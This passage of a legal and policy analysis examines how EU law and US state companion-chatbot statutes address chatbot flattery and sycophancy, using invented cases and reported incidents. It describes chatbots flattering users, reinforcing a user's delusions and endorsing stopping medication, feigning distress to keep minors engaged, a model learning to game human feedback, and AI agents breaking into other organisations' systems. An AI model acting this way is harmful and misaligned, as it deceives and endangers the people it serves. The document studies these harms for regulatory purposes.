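The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them from a leaked draft, including subscriptions that are hard to cancel, false claims about a product's popularity and confusing double negatives. None concerns praise. The closest are presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and constantly pressing people to change a decision, and a chatbot could do both in conversation. If the café owner declined the upgrade and the chatbot kept replying that a founder with her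 talent shouldn't settle for the free version, it would come close to both.

The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law from Parliament, so sycophancy could in principle be added later. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, values the blacklist because it sets clear boundaries, but nobody has a clear boundary for how much agreement is too much, so sycophancy would be an awkward addition.

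Article 17 takes a different approach to features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and "certain AI interactions". 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaked draft, describes the last of these as AI systems that prolong interaction by simulating a personal relationship. A companion app that expresses adoration for its users would fit that description, but an assistant that only approves a bad business plan might not.

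Companies would mainly have to let users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning them off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among people who told the Commission they supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in.

A switch would be easy to build, since Naveed and Fain needed only different written instructions, but it seems a particularly weak remedy for flattery. People who don't notice the flattery have no reason to look for a setting that removes it, and those who try the franker version may like it less. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use the switch as a defence against claims of manipulation, because the proposal doesn't make clear how Article 17 relates to the general bans.

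The US technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the Commission treats engagement as addiction without clinical evidence, and that books and television could also count as encouraging "excessive" use. This is a fair challenge to Article 17, since people may return to a pleasant chatbot because they like it. It is a weaker challenge to Article 10, under which an authority could object to false praise without claiming that anyone was addicted.

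In September, the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act. It would require chatbots that minors can use, including general-purpose ones, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for harm that may only emerge over time. Even the four-week study by Fang and colleagues couldn't show whether heavy use caused dependence. The two proposals are, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so courts have no settled meaning to rely on.

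The Digital Fairness Act would be easier to enforce than the directive. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. A developer accused of manipulating its users would find it hard to defend itself without pre-release measurements of sycophancy, though Articles 10 and 17 wouldn't directly require them.

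## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The Digital Fairness Act, by contrast, is unlikely to affect any chatbot before 2028. Article 5(1)(a) forbids harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids exploiting certain vulnerable people. Unlike the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, both provisions cover decisions unrelated to buying anything, such as whether to stop taking medication. But both also require significant harm, which the directive does not.

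### The conditions of each ban

A chatbot breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if all of these conditions are true:

1. A company places it on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.
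5. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Under Article 5(1)(b), the system must exploit a vulnerability that someone has because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", but it can use any technique to do so. It must also materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide, because the ban is based on the assumption that such people are already less able to protect themselves.

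The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The fullest explanation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, the Commission must follow them unless it can justify departing from them. This matters because the Commission's AI Office now enforces the ban against the largest chatbot companies. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the ban because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

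Two invented cases show how the conditions work. In the first, the café owner lives in the EU and loses €30,000 after a chatbot approves her flawed business plan. In the second, a retired teacher with long-standing bipolar disorder tells the chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages. Over four months it praises his insight, helps him decode the messages and agrees that his medication is clouding his mind. He stops taking it and ends up in hospital.

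| Condition | Café owner | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Met | Met |
| (a) Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable | Probably met, unless the company had good safeguards |
| (a) and (b) Material distortion of behaviour, as objective or effect | Doubtful | Probably met |
| (a) Impaired ability to decide, and a different decision | Probably not met | Probably met |
| (a) and (b) Significant harm | Large enough, but hard to link to the chatbot | Probably met |
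| (b) Vulnerability the ban covers | Not met | Met |
| (b) Exploitation of that vulnerability | Not met | Disputed |

### Why routine flattery probably falls outside the ban

A regulator could call the café owner's praise deceptive. In the Commission's view, deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people, or does deceive them, and that undermines their free choice. "The numbers look solid" was false, because the plan left out wages. The company would reply that the chatbot had made a mistake. The Commission accepts that hallucinations may fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. But sycophantic errors systematically lean towards what the user wants to hear, and she wouldn't learn that from a general warning about mistakes.

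The company could also argue that encouragement is lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover. The Commission describes persuasion as being open about its aims, giving people accurate information and helping them judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. The chatbot's reply fits neither description well, because it was inaccurate and she didn't notice the slant, but the company gained nothing from her lease. Consent can also matter, so someone who deliberately chose an encouraging personality would have a weaker complaint than someone who asked for an honest opinion.

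Her case is more likely to fail on the effect of the praise, because the Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour and she had decided to resign before she asked. An authority could instead consider the average user and act before the effect occurred, but it would still need sound evidence that the effect was likely. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain don't come close to showing that praise substantially reduces an adult's ability to make a business decision.

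Financial harm counts, so a loss of €30,000 could well be significant. But the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so an authority can't build a case by adding up small harms to millions of people, as the FTC sometimes can. The ban therefore doesn't cover most everyday flattery, including the kind that leaves someone a little less willing to apologise.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect her, because she has none of the vulnerabilities it covers. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as one, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting someone's loneliness might still breach Article 5(1)(a).

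### Why reinforcing a delusion probably falls within it

The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious, and it counts cumulative effects when deciding whether harm is significant. This is relevant to the teacher's case, because no single reply led to the hospitalisation. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Another is a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water. If users could reasonably be expected to follow that advice and suffer serious harm, the ban applies even if the company never intended the harm. Encouraging a man to stop taking his medication is very similar to the exercise example.

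The teacher's medical history would help an authority show that he made a decision he would not otherwise have made, especially if he had taken his medication reliably for years. Authorities normally consider the average member of an affected group, but they can look at a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it surely is in a four-month conversation about one man's beliefs.

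The company's likely defence, that nobody designed the chatbot to reinforce delusions, would not be enough by itself. The Commission says the ban can cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it to, and one of its examples is a model that learns to "game" human feedback during training. Sycophancy is usually explained in a similar way, and a footnote to the example cites a paper on the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban does not require intent to manipulate.

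The company's safeguards matter much more. The Commission does not treat "merely incidental" manipulation as purposeful if the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely harm. A company would have a weak claim to this exception if it had left its detection tools unconnected to its safety work, as Steven Adler said OpenAI did in the Brooks case.

The company might also blame the teacher's illness. The ban doesn't cover harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as a private event that leaves a user depressed. But the teacher described his beliefs to the chatbot for four months. OpenAI has also estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a large developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a user like him.

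Article 5(1)(b) covers long-term mental impairments, so the teacher's disorder qualifies. It is less clear whether a chatbot that flatters everyone exploits his disorder. The Commission says Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence where manipulation works regardless of a person's vulnerability. But it also says a company exploits disadvantaged groups if it knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows they are likely to suffer significant harm and fails to correct it. An authority could extend that reasoning to a company that knew its chatbot was reinforcing delusions.

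Allan Brooks's case would be harder to bring under Article 5(1)(b), because he had no history of mental illness. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (forthcoming, 2027), Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys describe "emergent vulnerabilities" that develop through the conversations themselves, and argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to the timing, intent and relational character of harms from companion chatbots. The Commission's guidelines answer much of the criticism about timing and intent, but courts could reject that interpretation. The criticism about vulnerability is stronger, because Brooks seems to have become vulnerable while using ChatGPT. A case like his would therefore depend on Article 5(1)(a).

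### What developers have to do

Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative systems but sets no protocol for testing for manipulation, no measure of sycophancy and no acceptable limit. It also doesn't require companies to publish test results. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI for the European consumer organisation BEUC, found Article 5 of limited use against companion apps, partly because it is so unclear which practices it bans.

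Developers have to work out for themselves how to show that a chatbot is outside the ban. The Commission expects them to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable harm before release. It suggests safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and clear information about limitations. It also recommends following industry standards, but there is no agreed standard for sycophancy.

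For users like the teacher, useful evidence would include:

- tests of the consumer app as well as the API
- long simulated conversations with users who express delusional beliefs, because a test of single replies could miss gradual reinforcement
- records of what the company changed after a bad result
- monitoring after release, with a way to intervene when a conversation becomes dangerous

An authority has to prove the breach, but a company that never tested will have little evidence that it took appropriate precautions. This gives developers a better reason to test than US deception law does, although bad results could still hurt a company that did nothing about them.

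Developers can't pass this responsibility on to their customers. OpenAI's help article *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* mentions "certain technical safeguards" and tells customers to avoid banned uses. That instruction makes sense if a customer builds a chatbot to run scams. But when ChatGPT flatters someone without being told to, the behaviour comes from OpenAI's own system. The Commission expects companies not to release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

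In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act but left both manipulation bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These new bans have applied since 2 December and include a safeguards test. A company that didn't intend its system to produce such material breaches them only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

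The manipulation bans have no such wording, so a developer's safeguards defence depends largely on the Commission's guidelines. A developer could argue that courts should apply the same principle to manipulation, though an opponent could answer that lawmakers could have added it to those bans and didn't.

### Why an AI notice doesn't disclose flattery

Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Chen, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*, 2026). A separate duty requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with it (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green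 light*, 2026).

These rules help when a chatbot poses as a human friend, but they do little for the café owner, who knew she was talking to a machine and may have trusted it partly for that reason. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her that the chatbot tends to agree with its users, and a machine-readable mark of the text's origin wouldn't help her judge whether the praise was deserved.

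Telling users that a chatbot is an AI doesn't protect a company from the manipulation ban either. The Commission thinks this can reduce deception, but accepts that the chatbot could still distort behaviour badly enough to breach Article 5.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches either manipulation ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. The fines go to public funds, so injured users have to seek compensation under other laws.

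The 2026 amendments changed who enforces the bans. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT. It is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise most companion apps that run on another company's model, so two chatbots that give the same flattering reply could fall under different regulators.

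On 31 August the EU added ChatGPT to its list of digital services subject to stricter rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports. For AI systems on that list, EU lawmakers want regulators to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. These assessments and audits could provide the first regular official look at ChatGPT's effects on users' mental well-being, although the AI Office can still investigate under Article 5 of the AI Act.

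The AI Office can demand documents, inspect a company's premises in the EU and order it to explain how its system works. It can also order a company to fix a breach or withdraw the system from the market, and impose daily penalties if the company doesn't comply.

The AI Office's most useful power against sycophancy may be its power to accept commitments from a company and make them binding. Like a US consent order, such commitments could require regular testing without a regulator having to set a limit for every chatbot. The AI Office would have to publish the main content of its decision, so outsiders would learn something about what the company had promised.

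Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is ongoing. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies two incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems as the first real test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked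 OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models.

There appears to be no public Article 5 case or complaint about a manipulative chatbot so far, though authorities may be handling complaints they haven't announced. Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million, but it did so under data protection law (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

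## What companion-chatbot statutes require

Twelve US states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Concern about teenage suicides prompted many of these laws, so they focus on crisis referrals and reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Some newer laws also restrict praise from chatbots, but almost entirely for minors.

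### The first laws in New York and California

New York's first law has applied since November 2025 and protects users of any age. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the company that provides the chatbot, which the law calls the operator, to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours after that. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires the operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

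New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025)). Users can't sue under this law themselves (National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*).

The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure, and every three hours it must repeat the notice and suggest a break. It must also publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide.

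From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. A low number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few users were in distress or that the chatbot failed to detect it.

Neither law regulates flattery. A companion app could tell a user every evening that he is a genius and that his family doesn't deserve him, and still comply with both laws if it sent the required notices and responded properly to any talk of suicide. Allan Brooks's conversations probably wouldn't have triggered a crisis referral for most of those three weeks, because he was talking about mathematics.

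California lets injured users sue. They can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees, and can ask a court to order changes. But the injury must result from a violation of the statute, so someone harmed by flattery would have to show that, for example, a missing crisis protocol caused the harm.

### When an assistant becomes a friend

Each state defines "companion" differently. Suppose a widower uses a general-purpose assistant, marketed as a productivity tool, for recipes and crossword clues. After a few weeks, he starts telling it about his day every evening. It remembers his late wife's name and answers warmly, but never brings up his feelings unless he does.

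New York's first law probably doesn't cover the widower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The system must do all three, and his assistant doesn't ask unprompted questions about emotions. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the company's marketing would count in its favour.

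Oregon copied the three features into *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), so the widower is probably outside that law too. Oregon's exemption for productivity software is narrower than New York's, because the software must operate "solely" for an exempt purpose. An assistant that did ask how he was coping would be more likely to count as a companion there.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they can do. The system must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. The widower's evenings with his assistant are good evidence that it can meet those needs. The law exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or research, but he uses his for company.

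The definition in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is broader still because it leaves out social needs. A system only has to give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions, so most assistants with a memory would qualify.

Colorado and Connecticut mostly avoid the question. Colorado regulates any publicly available system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Connecticut defines an AI companion as any model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Both states would cover the widower's assistant even if he only asked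 it for recipes.

The narrower definitions, which cover only purpose-built companions, would miss much of the documented harm from sycophancy because sycophancy doesn't depend on a simulated relationship. ChatGPT was a general assistant when it convinced Brooks that he had made a discovery, and the would-be café owner wanted business advice.

The statutes also exempt many narrower products. California, Washington and Oregon exempt video-game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, along with certain voice-activated speakers. Washington also exempts narrowly tailored teaching tools, and Oregon exempts educational software. It matters more for sycophancy that most of these laws put the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to users. A small company that builds a companion app on another developer's model is usually the operator, even though the flattery may have come from the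 developer's training.

### Praise designed to keep minors talking

SB 243 contains no rule against manipulative engagement, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes. Several states added one in 2026. These are the closest clauses to a rule on flattery:

- **Washington** requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".
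- **Oregon** requires reasonable measures against "a system of rewards or affirmations" that has the purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximising the time a user spends with the chatbot.
- **Idaho** forbids "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the operator gives them with the intent to increase engagement (Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026)).
- **Colorado** forbids points or rewards that encourage engagement, according to the official summary.

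All four protect only minors. Washington's rule applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's also applies if the operator has reason to believe a user is a minor, and Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages, so companies in those two states can less easily avoid the rules by not knowing a user's age.

Suppose a 15-year-old plays a companion app a song she has written. The app tells her she is the most gifted person it has ever met and that nobody else understands her music. Washington's clause fits this case well, but the state would have to show that the praise was excessive and "designed to" attach her to the app or keep her using it. In Oregon, she would have to show that the compliment was part of a system with a similar purpose. Idaho's clause probably doesn't apply, because a compliment isn't much like points.

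OpenAI explained the flattery in its sycophantic update as an accident of training. That could be a real defence under these purpose tests, but it is a weak one under the dark-pattern rules, which don't require intent. An app company would have more trouble with the purpose tests if it instructed its chatbot to adore users, or if it kept a flattering version because its trials showed that teenagers stayed longer.

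Washington's clause is also limited to praise, and a chatbot can agree with everything a teenager believes about her friends without complimenting her. The statute's list of techniques isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could argue that constant agreement also counts. The regulator would still have to show that the agreement caused the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship.

Other tactics are easier to identify. Washington and Oregon both target chatbots that feign distress or loneliness when a minor tries to leave, which some companion apps have been found to do. Neither clause mentions purpose. Washington also restricts statements designed to discourage breaks, outputs designed to isolate a minor from family and friends, and requests for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. Brooks allegedly received a similar sales pitch, though he was an adult.

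Idaho and Colorado require operators to take measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence. This would cover a chatbot that said it couldn't bear to be without the user, but not one that only told them they were always right.

Connecticut's law requires operators to detect and respond to talk of self-harm and to avoid "anthropomorphic deception", according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. It also includes safeguards for minors, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes as a potential ban on providing chatbots to children. Its crisis rules are broader than most. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats of harm to others or imminent violence. A similar rule might have applied when Alex Taylor told ChatGPT that he planned violence.

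### New York's ban on flattery

New York's second law goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from providing minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including any design feature that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user".

The clause doesn't mention purpose or harm, so it is no defense that the behavior arose by accident in training. The law clearly covers ChatGPT, because it applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, whether or not the system simulates a relationship. It exempts internal business systems, as well as customer-service, efficiency and research tools that can't respond on other topics.

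The ban also protects adults whose age the operator hasn't verified. An operator may provide the banned features only after using an approved method to determine that a user isn't a minor, and under the statute's default rules, asking users to confirm that they are over 18 isn't enough. If the café owner lived in New York and the operator hadn't verified her age, the chatbot's praise for her flawed business plan could be unlawful from January.

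An adult user would probably give up the protection against flattery quickly, because another of the twelve bans stops a chatbot from using personal matters it learned more than twelve hours earlier. Adults who want an assistant that remembers them will have to prove their age, and the operator can then flatter them as much as before.

The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. If a teenager shows a chatbot a good essay, the reply "this is well argued" is presumably allowed, but "you're a born writer" might not be. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built provides one possible test, since it checks whether the user's claim needed correcting. That test would help less with a compliment on a poem. The attorney general can issue regulations, and it would be good for the first to include a usable test for sycophancy.

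Another ban in the same list could make honest feedback slightly harder. Operators may not provide outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", which seems to rule out "I think your second paragraph is weak" as well as "I think you're brilliant". The chatbot could still explain what is wrong with the paragraph.

Only the attorney general can sue under the statute. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to pay damages, give up profits, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The statute prohibits providing an unsafe feature "to a covered user", which suggests that violations are counted per user rather than per flattering message. On that reading, a company whose chatbot flattered 10,000 teenagers could face up to $250 million in penalties. Idaho's penalties are $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 per operator,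 according to KIVI-TV, so a large developer could treat the maximum as a minor expense.

### California's testing and audit law

New York's second law bans particular outputs but doesn't require companies to test for them. California's second law, SB 1119, takes nearly the opposite approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier because he thought it might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots altogether, Newsday reported.

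The new law requires developers to assess the dangers their chatbots pose to children, explain what they did to remove those dangers and let an independent auditor check their compliance (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). According to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters, from July 2027 an operator would have to complete and document the assessment before releasing a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. The assessment would include a summary of the operator's test results for each harm the law covers.

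This requirement comes closer than anything else in these statutes to the testing that the attorneys general demanded in December 2025. It could reveal more about flattery than New York's ban, because a company would have to look for problems before anyone complained. But the law covers only risks to minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom LaCasse interviewed, says the law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour. A developer would have to test for sycophancy only if it counted as manipulation or contributed to another covered harm.

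How "substantially modified" is interpreted will matter too, because a company might decide that an update as subtle as OpenAI's in April 2025 doesn't need a new assessment.

SB 1119 also limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit may indirectly address flattery by interrupting the long conversations in which delusions tend to build up.

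In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services. The draft covered adults as well as minors. It would bar providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require a security assessment when they launched such a service.

The US statutes compare as follows:

| Law | Coverage | Flattery or engagement | Testing, audit or protocol | Disclosure | Enforcement |
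|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | No rule | Crisis protocol | Not human: at the start, then every 3 hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs | No rule | Crisis protocol | AI notice if users could be misled; every 3 hours for known minors; yearly crisis report | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual losses |
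| Washington | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Minors: excessive praise, feigned distress, discouraging breaks | Crisis protocol | At the start, then every 3 hours; hourly for minors | State consumer protection act, including private suits |
| Oregon | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Minors: systems of rewards or affirmations, feigned distress | Crisis protocol | AI notice if users could be misled; every 3 hours for minors; yearly public report | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual losses |
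| Idaho | Conversational AI services | Minors: unpredictable rewards, simulated dependence | Crisis protocol | AI notice if users could be misled; constant or every 3 hours for minors | Attorney general, $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 |
| Colorado | Public systems that mainly simulate conversation | Minors: rewards, simulated dependence | Crisis protocol, age estimation | AI notice; yearly report to the attorney general | $1,000 per violation |
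| Connecticut | AI that simulates human conversation | Safeguards against posing as human; extra ones for minors | Self-harm protocol | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Mostly the attorney general |
| New York, 2026 | Nearly all general chatbots | Flattery banned for minors and users of unproven age | Age checks | No new notice | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots, for risks to minors | Emotional manipulation, time limits | Risk assessment before release, independent audits | Alerts to parents about self-harm | Liability for failing to act |

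### What an "AI" notice can do

Notices are the most common duty in the table and probably the least useful against flattery. They may help someone who has come to believe a companion chatbot has feelings. But neither these statutes nor the EU AI Act requires notices to mention that a chatbot tends to agree with its users.

A reminder every three hours also comes too late to address bad advice, because a chatbot can approve a business plan in a single reply. More frequent reminders, such as the hourly ones for minors in Washington and Connecticut, would appear sooner but contain the same message.

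A notice would be more relevant if it warned of sycophancy and suggested asking the chatbot for the strongest case against a plan, though users might learn to ignore it. A state could require such a notice without defining how much flattery is excessive.

### The dispute over New York's law

Supporters of New York's second law wanted to regulate the product itself. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, praised lawmakers for a bill written with the attorney general and child-safety advocates and "not by the industry it regulates". More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed the bill. Levy reports that the head of Common Sense Media called it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country.

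The technology trade group CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. In its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), it argues that terms like "flattery or sycophancy" are too subjective for a company to know in advance whether it complies. It also warns that the law could eliminate AI tutors that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils, and might push teenagers towards foreign apps beyond the state's reach. CCIA would rather the law protect only children under 13.

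The complaint about vagueness is serious, and Gluck, who doesn't speak for the industry, made a similar point when she told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The wording CCIA objected to covered chatbots that put flattery "over the user's safety". The enacted version drops that condition, so it is arguably vaguer, and it also bans harmless flattery.

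A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold with all teenagers, and pupils who need encouragement would lose it. This worry has some basis, since Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful, although their study wasn't about children. Regulations that explicitly allowed accurate praise would remove much of the problem.

Washington's wording is less vague because it covers only excessive praise with a particular purpose. A tutoring chatbot that congratulated a pupil on a correct answer would be unlikely to violate it. But the narrower rule is harder to enforce, since evidence of purpose is usually inside the company. I think New York's approach is better suited to sycophancy, which developers often produce unintentionally, provided that the attorney general explains what it covers.

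CCIA's argument about foreign apps is weaker. New York's law applies to any operator with users in the state, and the attorney general can sue people outside the state. The law would be hard to enforce against a small overseas company, but so would most consumer laws.

AI companies have supported some chatbot bills. OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools, and a Google representative testified in favor of Idaho's bill, which is among the easiest on companies. Murray reports that some advocates thought the final version of Colorado's bill didn't go far enough, though Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported it, points out that total penalties have no cap.

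### Who can sue, and when

Private suits could matter most in Oregon, where the statute gives the attorney general no enforcement role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. A teenager there could claim $1,000 per violation without proving the amount of her loss, but she would have to show that the violation injured her. Proving that affirmations were part of a system to keep her engaged would probably require the company's internal documents. Few families would pay to obtain those documents to win $1,000, although the possibility of recovering lawyers' fees makes a case more realistic.

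Washington enforces its chatbot law through its existing consumer protection act. A breach of the chatbot law automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act, so the state wouldn't have to argue that a teenager couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury. Users can also sue, but the law doesn't guarantee them a fixed minimum payment, as LexBlog explains.

Most of these rules are too new to have been used. The laws in Washington, Oregon and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027, as do Connecticut's companion rules and New York's flattery ban. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on general consumer law, even though some of them had passed chatbot statutes. Idaho's statute doesn't take effect until July 2027.

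## Liability to injured users

Allan Brooks is suing OpenAI, although no chatbot statute was in force when ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery. He, other users and several bereaved families rely on product liability and negligence, which are ordinary injury law and award damages to the injured person. In February 2026 a judge grouped his case with eleven others under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)).

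Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because it can be strict, meaning they must prove that a defective product injured them but not that the company was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the idea to Roger Traynor, a California judge who argued that manufacturers can guard against hazards the public can't, and can insure against the cost. His reasoning applies quite well to chatbot flattery, because users often don't notice it and developers can measure it.

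Strict liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the café owner couldn't use it to recover her $30,000. The retired teacher, who stopped his medication after a chatbot agreed that it was clouding his mind, has a claim that fits strict liability much better because he ended up in hospital. Brooks falls between them because his harm was mainly psychological, and US courts have traditionally been reluctant to compensate distress without a physical injury.

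### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a fictional character on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. Garcia's complaint, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, focuses on how human the characters seemed. She alleged that they stammered, appeared to type, often insisted that they were real people and returned her son's affection. The case was more about simulated love than about agreeing with false beliefs.

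Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025, over the defendants' objection, that the app was a product, but only for claims that "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app was defective.

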